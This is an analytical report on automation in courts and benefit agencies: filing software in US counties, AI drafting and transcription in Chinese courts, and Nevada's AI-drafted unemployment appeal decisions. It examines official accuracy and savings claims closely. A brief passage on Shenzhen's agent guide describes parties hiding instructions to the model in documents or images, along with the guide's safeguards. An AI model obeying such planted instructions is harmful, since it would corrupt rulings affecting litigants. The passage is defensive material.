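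According to an interview with Casey Kennedy, the Texas courts' director of information services, in the National Center for State Courts' *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), the software got about 60% right at first, before it had learned from the courts' own data. An online version of the case study, the center's *Improving document processing with automation*, puts the current rate at almost 95% and calls this better than human performance. It gives no figure for humans and does not explain whether "right" refers to a whole filing or a single field. If 5% of the robot's 18,358 filings in Tarrant were wrong, that would be about 900, four times the number it returned. The 95% is not specific to Tarrant, so this only illustrates how much the number of errors and the number of returned filings can differ.

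Staff in Texas spent less time reviewing the software's output as it improved, and most of the time saved depends on this. Suppose that checking the software's work on an envelope takes one minute and processing the envelope by hand takes 2.15 minutes. If 60% of the output is right, the software saves about 0.3 minutes per envelope, because clerks have to redo the other 40%. At 95%, it saves one minute. If nobody checks the output, the software appears to save the full 2.15 minutes, but the remaining errors go into the record.

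### Vendor figures from Palm Beach, Fulton and Dallas

Palm Beach County, Florida, was an early customer. According to Tyler's presentations, the software saves the county $1.9 million a year and processes over 40% of filings without human involvement. Henry Sal, who is in charge of AI automation at Tyler and previously ran the company that developed the software, writes in *On the Docket* (2025) that the county now automates more than 50,000 documents a month and that people review about half of them. The Palm Beach County Clerk's announcement, *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025), confirms that the office uses AI to process court records and to review applications from people who say they can't afford court costs, but it gives no numbers.

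Tyler calculated expected savings for two other counties by assuming that a clerk costs $50,000 a year. If it did the same for Palm Beach, the $1.9 million is the value of 38 clerks' time, which doesn't mean that the office employs 38 fewer people.

Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control* gives more detailed figures for Fulton County, Georgia. The software processed more than 83,000 documents, 93% of them without a person, and "reclaimed" more than 5,400 staff hours. Those hours equal 3.4 full-time posts at 1,600 hours a year, or 2.6 at the 2,080 hours (a 40-hour week with no leave) that Tyler appears to use in its Texas estimates. But at the stated pace of nearly 12,000 documents a month, the county reached this total in about seven months, so the saving over a full year would be about 9,300 hours, or between 4.5 and 5.8 posts.

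The saving works out to roughly four minutes per document, which is plausible if it includes docketing. It is unclear whether Tyler subtracted the hours county staff spent configuring and testing the software. The time to acceptance fell by only 8–12%, although the software runs day and night and handled 56% of the documents after hours.

Software fully processes 90% of family and civil filings in the district courts of Dallas County, Texas, according to Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale*. The figure probably covers only the document types automated so far, because the county expects to double its automated volume by adding the rest.

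### Faster intake and the Monday pile

In the Texas court that Kennedy described, faster intake moved the queue to the next stage. The software accepted filings all weekend, and the staff who handle the later stages arrived on Monday to find two and a half days' worth waiting. They said this made them feel always behind. The court now runs the software only during business hours.

Kennedy's account does not name the county, but the Texas Judicial Council reports that Tarrant County stopped running its robots at night and on weekends so that staff could catch up. The 2024 presentation makes the same point as a joke and says that lawyers and judges needed time too.

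The restriction makes the work less stressful but doesn't reduce the amount of it. People still file at weekends, and those filings now wait in the queue for acceptance instead of on the desks of the staff who deal with them next. A lawyer who files on Friday night has to wait until Monday to learn that the court has accepted her document. The court has given up one of the software's main advantages because staff at the other stages could not make use of it.

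Faster intake helps litigants only if the later stages keep up. In Dallas, filings used to sit in the queue for 48 hours before reaching judges, who now receive them within a day, according to Ashley Arnold, the county's court technology manager. This is an improvement, but it saves only about a day in a case that may last months.

### Hillsborough County's 50 posts

Arnold also says of the Dallas software, "We're not replacing staff." Tyler Technologies expected it to save over $650,000 a year, the cost of about 13 clerks at $50,000 each. Tyler says the county handles more filings with its existing staff and avoids hiring costs. Staffing had already dipped before the county introduced the software, so automation may have reduced the number of new posts without causing any dismissals.

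The clerk's office in Hillsborough County, Florida, which includes Tampa, cut nearly 50 jobs, more than 7% of its workforce, after Victor Crist took over as clerk in January 2025. The Tampa Free Press headline *Hillsborough County Clerk Leverages AI And Returns Millions To Taxpayers* could easily lead readers to conclude that software replaced those workers.

The article gives little support for this. It does not mention filing software, and the only use of AI it describes is a review of banks' proposals for the county's business, in which people verified every score and citation. It attributes the job cuts to a restructuring in which the office also dropped tasks and services it considered unnecessary. At the same time, Crist raised the minimum wage from $15 to $20 an hour, set up a training department and assigned trained clerks to judges who previously had little or no such help.

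The budget figures also suggest that the cuts did not fall mainly on filing clerks. Crist's 14% budget cut was $4.08 million, which matches 14% of the county commission's $29.1 million contribution the previous year, according to the Hillsborough County Clerk's *FY 25 Adopted Budget Schedules*. The commission funds court technology, buildings and 120 of the office's 702 posts, in departments such as payroll, audit and county finance. Court fees fund the 406 posts in court operations, where clerks process cases. Nearly 50 posts would be a very large share of 120, so some of the cuts probably fell elsewhere, possibly in court operations.

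The size of Hillsborough's cut is another reason to doubt that filing software explains it. Fifty posts at 1,600 hours each come to 80,000 hours a year, more than eight times Fulton's saving over a full year. Palm Beach's 38 posts would come closer to Hillsborough's 50, if that estimate is sound. Filing software may have contributed in Hillsborough, but the restructuring is enough to explain the cut.

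### What a wrong entry can cost

Most docketing errors are harmless, such as a misspelt name that a clerk later corrects, but others can affect the outcome of a case. If the software enters a tenant's answer under the wrong case number, the record of her case shows no response, and the landlord can ask for a default judgment. A request for a hearing that the software docketed as a routine notice may never reach the judge. If the software wrongly returns a document on the last day for filing, the lawyer has to correct and resubmit it, and the court's rules determine whether the original date still counts. Texas keeps documents marked as sensitive out of its public search system, so a wrong entry there could expose someone's private information.

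An error can do more damage when one entry sets off several actions. In Fulton, once a creditor files a notice that the debtor has paid, the software closes the case, notifies the parties and triggers the payment steps in the county treasury. Staff used to handle these tasks separately, and any of them might have seen that the notice belonged to another case.

Clerks check the filings that the software flags as doubtful, but the errors that matter most are in the filings it does not flag. Staff will catch some of these later, when they prepare for a hearing and find a document missing. Lawyers will catch others because they follow the docket in their own cases. A tenant without a lawyer may not know that the docket exists, and may first learn of the mistake from a judgment against her.

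None of the accounts from Texas, Florida and Georgia reports how many filings the software docketed wrongly, or who noticed the errors. An office could estimate the number by having a clerk re-examine a sample of the filings the software docketed. At 2.15 minutes each, 200 filings would take about seven hours.

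## AI drafting and speech recognition in Chinese courts

Chinese courts use language models to read case files and draft judgments, and speech recognition to write the record of hearings. The software supports decisions, but a judge makes every ruling. Shenzhen's intermediate court reports that each judge handled 744 cases in 2025, up by half from 2024. Ten Shanghai courts replaced note-taking clerks with software in 2020.

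### Many cases, few judges

Caseloads in Chinese courts had been growing for years before the courts had language models. *“Many Cases, Few Judges” and the Vanishing Three-Judge Trial* (Michelson, 2022) reports that the average number of cases per frontline judge rose from 79 to 113 nationwide between 2011 and 2016, and from 147 to 260 in Zhejiang, a wealthy coastal province. The number of judges in a court depends more on the local population than on the number of cases, so busy courts could not simply appoint more. A reform then capped the number of judges. From 2015, courts also turned assistant judges, many of whom had been hearing their own cases, into assistants who support a judge.

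The annual report of the Supreme People's Court (2026) says that courts across China concluded 36.2 million cases in 2025, 8.9% more than in 2024. The court still lists "many cases, few judges" among its main problems.

Judges have also become more personally responsible for their rulings. In the past, frontline judges often sent difficult cases to court leaders for approval. The official principle is now that the judges who hear a case decide it and answer for the decision. Papagianneas (2023) argues in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* that court leaders can still intervene in sensitive cases, and that digital platforms help them find those cases.

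### From filing to draft judgment in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's system began operating in June 2024 and covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. A fact sheet by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat, *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), describes its main parts.

When a bank files a claim against a customer over an unpaid loan, for example, the software checks whether the claim meets the requirements for registration. It then organises the documents so that the judge can quickly find the contract, the payments and the customer's defence. Before the hearing, it suggests relevant rules and drafts an outline of questions.

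During the hearing, the software records and analyses what both sides say. In Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, senior judge Fu Luqi says the system detected inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates in a complex case. She asked the parties about them and resolved a long dispute in a single hearing.

The judge then confirms the key facts and decides the outcome, and the software drafts a judgment to match. According to Newsgd, preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes. The judge has to review, amend and approve the work at each stage, and the system keeps a record.

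The judge decides before seeing the draft, so the draft can't influence the decision. But by then the software has organised the file and picked out the rules and similar cases, which may all influence the decision. Writing the reasons can also test the decision, since a judge who struggles to justify an outcome may realise that it is wrong. A language model can write fluent reasons for either outcome, so a judge who relies on one may miss this chance to notice a mistake.

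By March 2025, the system had helped judges read 170,000 case files and draft 160,000 judgments. Newsgd reports that judges used it in 95% of Shenzhen's civil, commercial and administrative cases. But the city's courts handle about 700,000 cases a year, so 160,000 drafts in roughly nine months would cover about 30% of all cases, or perhaps half of the civil ones. In many of the cases in the 95%, judges must therefore have used only the system's other functions.

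### Three figures for cases per judge

The figure of 744 comes from a social media post by the court that Zheng cites in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. It was 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province. Earlier official figures are hard to reconcile with one another.

| Who and when | Cases per judge |
|---|---|
| All judges, annual figure published in 2024 | Nearly 600 a year |
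| All judges, 2024 (744 minus 249) | 495 a year |
| All judges, 2025 | 744 a year |
| Civil and commercial judges, July–September 2023 | 33 a month |
| Civil and commercial judges, July–September 2024 | 49 a month |

The first figure, about 597 cases per judge, is 700,000 cases divided by 1,173 judges. From that baseline, the increase to 744 is about 25%, half of what the court announced. The two baselines may count different things. The 700,000 could include cases still pending at the end of the year, while the 495 covers only completed ones. The monthly figures give some support to the lower baseline, since 495 a year is about 41 a month, midway between 33 and 49, as expected if output rose halfway through 2024. However, the monthly figures cover only civil and commercial judges, so the match may be a coincidence.

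The quarterly figures, which China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) also gives, imply that the number of judges fell, so the rise in cases per judge overstates the growth in output. Between July and September 2024, the courts concluded 87,000 civil and commercial cases, 31% more than a year earlier, while cases per judge rose by 48.5% to 49 a month. These figures imply about 590 judges, down from about 670 a year earlier. With 670 judges, the average would have been about 43 cases a month. So of the 16 extra monthly cases per judge, about 10 came from higher output and 6 from having fewer judges.

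The remaining judges each completed more cases, but we don't know where the other 80 went. If some became assistants or moved to a mediation team, they may have kept working on the same cases without being counted.

### What counts as a case

A 50% rise in one year is far above the national trend. If Shenzhen's total had grown by 8.9%, as the country's did, the number of judges would have had to fall by more than a quarter to produce that rise. Either the city's courts completed far more cases than before or they counted them differently.

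A change in national rules makes the second explanation plausible. Until 2025, courts usually sent a dispute to mediation first and registered it as a case only if mediation failed. Now they register it first. The Supreme People's Court excludes successfully mediated disputes from both years when it calculates growth, because the totals would not otherwise be comparable. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen court did the same, and the difference could be large. According to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025), mediation resolved more than 12.18 million disputes nationwide in a year, equal to over a third of the number of cases courts concluded in 2024.

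Mediation also affects which gains can be attributed to the software. Shenzhen's system gives mediators legal information and similar cases, and predicts which disputes will be hard to settle. If this leads to more settlements, it helps the parties and the court, but a settled dispute takes much less of a judge's time than one that ends in a contested judgment.

A Shenzhen judge could have completed more cases in 2025 partly because more of them were easy. Across China, 29% of the cases that courts concluded that year were enforcement cases, in which the court collects on an existing judgment or order. These grew by almost 16%, compared with 9% for civil cases. Loan disputes, the largest group of civil cases, grew by about 14%. Many of them involve standard contracts and simple sums, which suit automated drafting. The Shenzhen court's announced totals do not separate judgments from settlements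 and withdrawals, so they don't show how much its case mix changed.

### The staff outside the ratio

The number of cases per judge doesn't account for the other staff who help judges. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court employs judges' assistants on contract. According to its 2024 accounts, the court moved the cost of these assistants and its auxiliary police from project spending to basic spending that year. Mainly as a result, basic spending rose by 149 million yuan and project spending fell by 126 million. The two groups therefore probably cost the court more than 100 million yuan a year, out of total spending of 628 million.

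The accounts cover only the intermediate court, not the city's district courts, and do not give the number of assistants. Without that number, readers cannot calculate cases per staff member or tell whether the court hired more assistants as it introduced the software. An assistant who checks drafts and corrects summaries can also raise the judge's output.

The accounts also do not show that the software saved money. In 2024, the court's funding rose by 23 million yuan, mainly for digital court projects. Its 2026 budget is 4.9% smaller than its 2025 budget, but the court attributes this to general austerity and a new budgeting method.

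### Falling appeals

The Legislative Council Secretariat also reports that the system shortened the average case by 38 days and reduced the appeal rate by 24%. It does not give the original case length or appeal rate. If, for example, 10% of parties had appealed before, a 24% reduction would bring the rate to 7.6%.

Appeals were also falling elsewhere in China. *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* (Feng, 2026), a Xinhua report on commercial and related civil cases, gives a national appeal rate of 2.88% in 2025, down 19.5% from the year before. The periods and types of case differ from Shenzhen's, so the two declines aren't directly comparable, but the national decline makes Shenzhen's less striking. The Supreme People's Court credits better first-instance work in general. It also reports lower appeal rates in regions that tested its new national case-management platform, which did not include Guangdong,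 Shenzhen's province. Several reforms could therefore have contributed to the improvement.

A more useful figure would be the reversal rate, the share of appealed judgments that the higher court changes. Shenzhen has not published this rate for cases that used the software. Even this rate could miss some errors, because the intermediate court that built the system also hears appeals from the city's district courts. If judges at both levels rely on summaries that leave out the same document, the appeal may not correct the mistake. A sample check by people working from the original files would avoid this problem.

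### Hearings without clerks in Shanghai

Chinese law requires a clerk to record what happens at a trial, so the clerk's typing speed used to limit how fast people could speak in court. China Justice Observer (2019) describes an experienced lawyer talking at a tenth of normal speed so the clerk could take down every argument. The Supreme People's Court ordered full audio and video recording of trials in 2010, and in 2017 it told courts to produce transcripts with speech recognition where conditions allowed.

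KrASIA's *Shanghai judicial courts start to replace clerks with AI assistants* describes a six-month pilot in ten Shanghai courts in 2020. Software transcribed hearings, retrieved files and displayed digital evidence. Clerks moved to preparing trials but could still take notes at hearings the court considered complicated.

Xu Shiliang, deputy president of one of the courts, expected clerks to have more time to assist with judicial work and judges to concentrate better because they would no longer have to keep an eye on the clerk's notes. Wang Jian, a judge at the same court, expected a more accurate and complete record. Both were speaking at the start of the pilot.

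The clerks lost a task, but the plan did not call for cutting their posts. Shenzhen also still uses stenographers, and its court support centre lists assigning and training them among its duties in its 2026 budget.

Judges rely on the transcripts that speech recognition produces, although the software makes no legal decisions. If a borrower says "I did not receive the money" and the software drops the "not", the transcript contains an admission she never made. Someone who notices the error can correct it using the recording. A clerk in the room might have asked her to repeat the sentence. Without a clerk, the judge has to follow the argument and watch the transcript at the same time.

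Shanghai's courts have since automated some of the supervision of judges, using software from 2023 to flag flaws in how judges had handled cases. The city's high court later issued a tender, 上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求, for tools that would help judges while they worked on a case, for instance by extracting its key facts.

### The effect of removing the clerk

The best attempt to measure what these changes achieved is *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness* (Lou, 2025), a doctoral thesis in business administration at the University of Hong Kong. Lou studied two reforms, automatic transcription and the later "trial without clerk", using court judgments, livestreamed trials and internal records of where courts had introduced the technology.

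The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in courts that adopted a reform with the change in courts that did not. Suppose the average hearing falls from 60 minutes to 50 in the first group and from 60 to 57 in the second. The estimated effect is 7 minutes, because hearings in the first group would probably have become 3 minutes shorter without the reform. The Shenzhen figures come from comparing the city only with its own past, and the whole change is attributed to the software.

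Lou concludes that the reforms significantly improved efficiency and effectiveness, and attributes this to simpler record-keeping, fewer language difficulties in hearings and better use of staff time. Lou also found that the gains did not come from giving court staff more work. This matters because removing a clerk could simply shift the work of correcting the transcript to the judge.

The thesis's abstract does not give the sizes of these effects, and a statistically significant effect can be very small. The method assumes that both groups of courts would have developed similarly without the reform. That assumption would be wrong if well-run courts adopted the technology first, or if they simplified their procedures at the same time. Published judgments and livestreams also do not cover every case. In 2025, Chinese courts published about 11 million judgments online and concluded 36.2 million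 cases, though not every case ends in a judgment. If courts published routine cases more readily, the results might not apply to difficult ones.

### The rule that judges decide

In its December 2022 Opinions on AI in the judiciary, the Supreme People's Court set out the principle that AI may only assist in trials. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated this principle before the national legislature in March 2026 and said that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Liu Guixiang, another of the court's judges, warned of bias, a lack of transparency and leaks of private data, according to Yoo's *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (2025).

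The people who built the Shenzhen system set out more detailed rules in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide written for the Shenzhen court and three research institutions. It covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Shenzhen began using several such agents together in 2026. The guide warns that judges may hand over too much, for example by telling the system to "generate the judgment" without first establishing the facts and the legal reasoning. The judge would still sign the judgment but would no longer be exercising real judicial power.

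The guide therefore prohibits software from recommending a ruling or producing a conclusion with one click, and says systems should block such requests. It requires a person to confirm every key decision before the software continues. The guide also covers a risk that older court software did not have. A party could hide instructions to the language model in a document or image, or cite an invented statute that the model then treats as real. The guide says courts should not normally feed raw case documents directly to an agent, and should check legal sources against an approved database.

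These precautions are sensible, but a judge could give the required confirmation without reading the contract. The rules forbid the software to decide cases but set no minimum time for reading the file. Li Bin, a lawyer cited by Caixin, wants judges to go through the details of a case themselves and not rely on AI summaries.

### About two hours per case

At 1,600 working hours a year, a judge with 744 cases has about 129 minutes for each. With 495 cases, she would have 194, so the increase leaves her with 65 fewer minutes per case. In those 129 minutes, she has to read the file, hold the hearing, decide the case and check the draft.

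Faster drafting could make up for most of the loss, since a judge who prepares a judgment in 5 minutes instead of 60 saves 55 minutes. But if the software drafts judgments in only 30% of cases, as the figures up to March 2025 suggest, the average saving is about 17 minutes per case. Use may have grown since then, and quicker file review also saves time. In Suzhou, another large city, 655 judges used similar software for 132,000 cases, and China Daily reports that reading and drafting took about half as long in most of them. The rest of the difference in Shenzhen would have to come from easier cases, more help from assistants, longer hours, a change in counting or less careful work.

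Two hours per case may be enough. Michigan's district judges spend 10 minutes on an average general civil case, and Michelson notes that 300 cases a year would seem light to judges in many countries. But judges' work differs widely between countries, and Chinese judges long did much of the preparation themselves. The average also doesn't show how much time is left for hard cases. If 600 simple cases out of the 744 take an hour each, the judge has almost seven hours for each of the other 144, but if the simple cases take two hours each, she has less than three.

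Such a caseload, like a daily quota, gives a judge a reason to accept plausible drafts, and supervision may add to the pressure. The Shenzhen system monitors each stage of a case and warns of potential problems, partly to make rulings more uniform. If a warning reaches the judge's superiors, the judge could have to explain any departure from the usual result. Papagianneas describes platforms in Jiangxi and Yibin that make judges' work more visible to court leaders, though his evidence comes from official reports, not from observing the platforms in use.

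Court leaders also review cases. According to the Supreme People's Court, they reviewed 14.16 million in 2025, equal to 39% of the number concluded. Their review could catch an odd result or a badly reasoned judgment, but a leader who reads only the judgment would not notice if the software had left a document out of its summary.

### Perfunctory trials before AI

The software should be compared with judges who are short of time. Michelson argues that growing caseloads had already made Chinese civil justice perfunctory. The law required panels of three for many cases, but often only one member did the work. The other two might read files from their own cases during the hearing, leave after the opening or sign a judgment they had barely looked at. Some presiding judges reportedly forged their colleagues' signatures. At a court in Yiwu, a trading city in Zhejiang, judges competed to hold the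 most trials in a day, and the winning total reached 35.

Courts later relied more on simplified procedures with a single judge. Michelson, who studies divorce cases, finds that courts gained efficiency by sacrificing fair procedure, particularly for women. His data come from published judgments, which list the members of a panel but can't show whether they took part, so for the sham panels he relies on accounts by judges and court researchers. These accounts come from several provinces and agree closely, but they don't establish how common the practice was.

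This history somewhat supports the case for software. A program that compares every payment with the loan contract may find an error that two inattentive panel members would have missed, as apparently happened in Fu's courtroom. The history also shows why formally requiring human review gives weak protection. Chinese courts already required three people to examine a case, and overworked judges met that requirement by supplying three signatures.

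The software's effect depends on what courts do with the time it saves. Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* cites an official report from 2022 that AI had cut judges' workload by more than a third. Four years later, the Supreme People's Court still complains of too many cases for too few judges, and Shenzhen presents the higher number of cases per judge as its main success. The court plans to extend the system to dozens of other cities. If those cities also use the saved time to give each judge more cases, judges will have less time to check each draft.

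## AI-drafted unemployment appeal decisions in Nevada

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) has bought a tool that uses a Google language model to draft decisions on unemployment benefit appeals. A state employee called a referee hears each appeal, checks the draft and signs the decision, so the tool is decision support. DETR obtained approval for the contract in August 2024, when it was still working through a backlog from the pandemic. In March 2026 the backlog had subsided, but the tool was still weeks from launch.

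### From the hearing to the signed decision

Suppose a hotel cook quits because his manager keeps changing his shifts, and the agency refuses him benefits. He appeals, and he and the hotel present evidence and testimony to a referee at a hearing. Without the tool, the referee then reviews the testimony and documents, looks up the law and issues a written decision within 30 days. DETR's head of IT, Carl Stanfield, says in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* that a very simple decision takes 15 minutes to write, and one with several witnesses and many documents can take a day.

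The referee still holds the hearing, over Zoom. Software transcribes it and passes the transcript and the evidence to the language model. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it also searches a database for passages relevant to the case and gives them to the model. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the database holds Nevada's unemployment law and previous appeal cases. The model then produces an analysis and a recommendation to approve, deny or modify the claim.

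If the referee agrees with the draft, she signs it. If she disagrees, she revises it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that two state workers will be involved, but does not explain what the second one does. DETR also planned a committee to look for bias and invented facts. It would meet weekly while the agency adjusted the model and quarterly after launch.

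Nevada's software recommends an outcome as well as drafting the decision, whereas in Shenzhen the judge decides the outcome before the software drafts the judgment. The Nevada referee has heard the witnesses and may already have made up her mind, but no published description includes a requirement that she record her view before she opens the draft. Recording it would take a minute and would let the agency measure how often drafts change referees' minds.

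### The delayed launch

DETR started working with Google in September 2023 and ran dozens of tests on hearing transcripts before it agreed to the contract. The Nevada Board of Examiners, made up of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state, approved the purchase in August 2024. The board's meeting papers (2024) list a federally funded agreement for $1,025,750 with Carahsoft, a technology reseller, running until July 2025. DETR expected to launch the tool within several months.

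By March 2026, the project's total price was $2.6 million, about two and a half times the original contract, and the agency had spent $1.1 million of it. The launch was late because the tool was not accurate enough. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent that the agency had fixed both problems, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

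The contract required 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the state wanted the actual rate to be somewhat higher. Old appeals are convenient for such tests because the agency already knows what the referee decided. But the tool's database also contains old appeals, so unless DETR removed the test cases, the tool could have looked up the answers. The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of appeals referees reject. If they reject 70%, a program that rejected every appeal would be right 70% of the time.

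It is unclear whether referees now use the tool on live appeals. In March 2026 the agency planned to start "in the coming weeks". The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, describes the tool as already rolled out but gives no launch date. None of these accounts reports how many decisions the tool has drafted or how often referees change them. If the agency investigates every disagreement, as it said it would, it will have the data to calculate an override rate.

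### Thirtyfold faster and 99.99% accurate

Long before March 2026, officials were describing the use of AI at DETR as a success.

| Date | What officials said | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | A ruling within five minutes, against an average of three hours by hand | Appeals |
| October 2024 | A pilot had greatly reduced the backlog | Appeals |
| May 2025 | Two minutes to draft a decision and three to five to check it | Appeals |
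| May 2025 | 30 times faster and 99.99% accurate | "Prescreening" claims |
| 2025 | Turnaround time down by up to 75% | Appeals |
| March 2026 | Five minutes to draft a decision and 10 to 30 to check it | Appeals |

In StateScoop's *Nevada is using AI to prescreen unemployment claims*, Timothy Galluzi, Nevada's chief information officer, says that AI has sped up the approval of claims 30-fold with 99.99% accuracy, and that two senior analysts still approve or deny each one. Taken literally, these figures are about original claims, not the drafting of appeal decisions. Slides by the State of Nevada's IT office also describe AI that analyses claims data and guides users, which sounds like a different tool.

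However, the article may be loosely describing the appeals tool. Galluzi had praised the tool's pilot in an earlier interview, StateScoop's *AI expedited claims appeals process in Nevada*, and the appeals process also involves two staff members. The thirtyfold figure fits too, since three hours by hand is 30 times the roughly six minutes that Stanfield gave that same month for drafting and checking an appeal decision.

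If Galluzi did mean appeals, his figure of 99.99% accuracy is not credible. It allows one error in 10,000, and to be reasonably confident of that, the agency would have had to check about 30,000 results without finding a mistake. Its entire backlog of appeals had peaked at just over 40,000. Ten months later, the agency was still holding back the tool because of its accuracy, although the contract allowed one error in ten. If he meant prescreening, "accurate" could refer to a much easier task, such as noticing that a form lacks a date.

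The other 2025 claims are clearly about appeals. Route Fifty describes the tool as already in use and reports the state's estimate that it made the process four times faster. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, an award entry to the national association of state chief information officers, announces the tool's "successful implementation" and a cut of up to 75% in turnaround time, the same fourfold speed-up. Neither account fits a launch that was still pending in March 2026. Officials most likely described a pilot as if it were routine practice.

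### How the backlog shrank

At the height of the pandemic, Nevada received 200,000 unemployment claims a week, ten times the usual number. By the time Sewell took over the agency in 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported just over 10,000 in mid-2024, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic. That September, Sewell told Gizmodo that fewer than 5,000 were left.

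Most of this decline came before the Board of Examiners approved the contract, and by then the agency had run only dozens of tests. The tool therefore can't explain the drop of some 35,000 cases, although Galluzi credited the pilot in October 2024 with greatly reducing the backlog, and Stanfield linked the tool in May 2025 to the agency being "pretty much caught up." The tool may have helped with the last few thousand appeals, but referees had cleared most of the backlog by hand as new claims fell.

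According to the award entry, the agency also consistently exceeds the timeliness benchmarks of the "DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). This is probably a mistake for the Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes. A small queue would make such benchmarks easier to meet, with or without AI.

### Which appeals take less time

In March 2026, DETR estimated that writing a decision without AI takes between 10 minutes and several hours, and that checking an AI draft takes 10 to 30 minutes. The table applies the formula for time saved to these figures and to the earlier estimates of 15 minutes, three hours and a full day for writing a decision without AI. It assumes that longer cases take longer to check, and that redoing a rejected draft takes as long as writing the decision without AI. It excludes the AI's five minutes of drafting because the referee can do other work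 during that time.

| Time by hand | Time to check the draft | Saving if every draft is right | Saving if the referee redoes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0 minutes | −1 minute |
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 3 hours | 30 minutes | 150 minutes | 132 minutes |
| 8 hours | 30 minutes | 450 minutes | 402 minutes |

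The tool saves no time on the simplest appeals, or adds a little. With a 10% error rate, a 10-minute check saves time only if writing the decision by hand would take at least 11 minutes, and a 30-minute check only if it would take at least 33. State senator Skip Daly doubted that the tool would save time if people still had to review its work, and he is right about the simplest appeals. On long cases the tool saves a lot of time, even after allowing for errors.

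The agency's estimate doesn't make clear whether each of the two state workers would spend 10 to 30 minutes on a case. If so, the savings would be smaller. But assuming that referees would redo a draft from scratch is pessimistic, since they can replace a wrong citation in a few minutes. In 2025 Stanfield put the checking time at three to five minutes. At that speed the tool would save time on even the simplest cases, so much of its apparent benefit depends on how quickly the referee reads.

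The tool also speeds up only the writing. If a hearing takes an hour and the decision takes three, the referee spends four hours on the case. With the tool, she would spend an hour on the hearing and an average of 48 minutes on the decision, which makes her a little over twice as fast. That would be a considerable improvement, but far less than 30 times. DETR's figures don't include the number of referees, so they can't be used to calculate cases per referee before or after the tool was introduced.

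Whether the project pays for itself depends on how many long cases it handles. If a referee's time costs $50 an hour, the $2.6 million would pay for 52,000 hours. At 132 minutes saved per case, the tool would have to draft about 24,000 decisions to save that much time. It could have reached that number with the 2023 backlog, but will take much longer with a normal flow of appeals.

### Thirty minutes for a five-hour hearing

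The appeals with the largest savings are also the hardest to check. Some hearings last five hours, which at 150 words a minute makes a transcript of about 45,000 words. Reading it takes three hours at a brisk pace, so a referee who spends 30 minutes on the draft has to rely mostly on her memory and notes. Stanfield considers this sufficient because referees took part in the hearing and know what to look for. Having been there gives them an advantage over the Michigan staff who handled fraud cases without meeting the claimant, but memory is less reliable for the tenth document in a file than for a witness's main story.

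Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the tool would save time only if the review was very cursory, which is true of short cases. In long cases, the tool could save time even with a thorough review. If a decision takes eight hours without the tool, a referee could reread the whole transcript, spend another half hour on the draft and redo one draft in ten, and still save more than three and a half hours on average. DETR could therefore require much more thorough checks in complex appeals and keep a good part of the time savings.

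An error that the referee misses may be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, said that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. Suppose the hotel cook submitted an email complaining about his shifts, but the tool overlooks it. The draft states that he never raised the problem with his employer, and the referee signs it. The court may have to accept that statement. If the draft cited the wrong statute, his lawyer could point this out and the court could correct it. The tool's failure to read all the documents was therefore the more worrying of the two problems in testing.

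Gizmodo also cited a study by researchers at Yale and Stanford, in which commercial legal research tools that use retrieval gave incorrect or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models are much better. The study also covered a wider range of legal questions than a tool for one state's unemployment rules would face. But it shows that a model can give a wrong answer even with the right database.

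The 90% requirement does not establish that the tool is at least as good as a human. That comparison would also need to take into account how often referees are wrong when they write decisions themselves, a figure DETR hasn't given. Amy Perez, who oversaw the modernisation of unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, thought the tool could be worthwhile if claimants got their money sooner and referees had enough time for their reviews. But she said agencies should use such tools only after establishing that they are at least as good as a human.

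### Objections and the agency's replies

State senator Dina Neal objects that the agency will process people's appeals with AI without their consent or knowledge. Driscoll adds that claimants cannot opt out and that it is unclear whether the agency will tell them. Sewell and his staff reply that a person reviews everything and that the AI does not make the final decision. That does not answer Neal's objection, since a claimant might still want to know how the referee arrived at the text.

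Agencies do not usually ask claimants to approve the software that staff use, and an opt-out would matter less if the review were thorough. Telling claimants that a program drafted the decision is easier to justify, because it would help to catch errors. The cook knows which documents he submitted, so if he learned from the notice that the program might have missed some, he would know what to look for before his time to appeal ran out.

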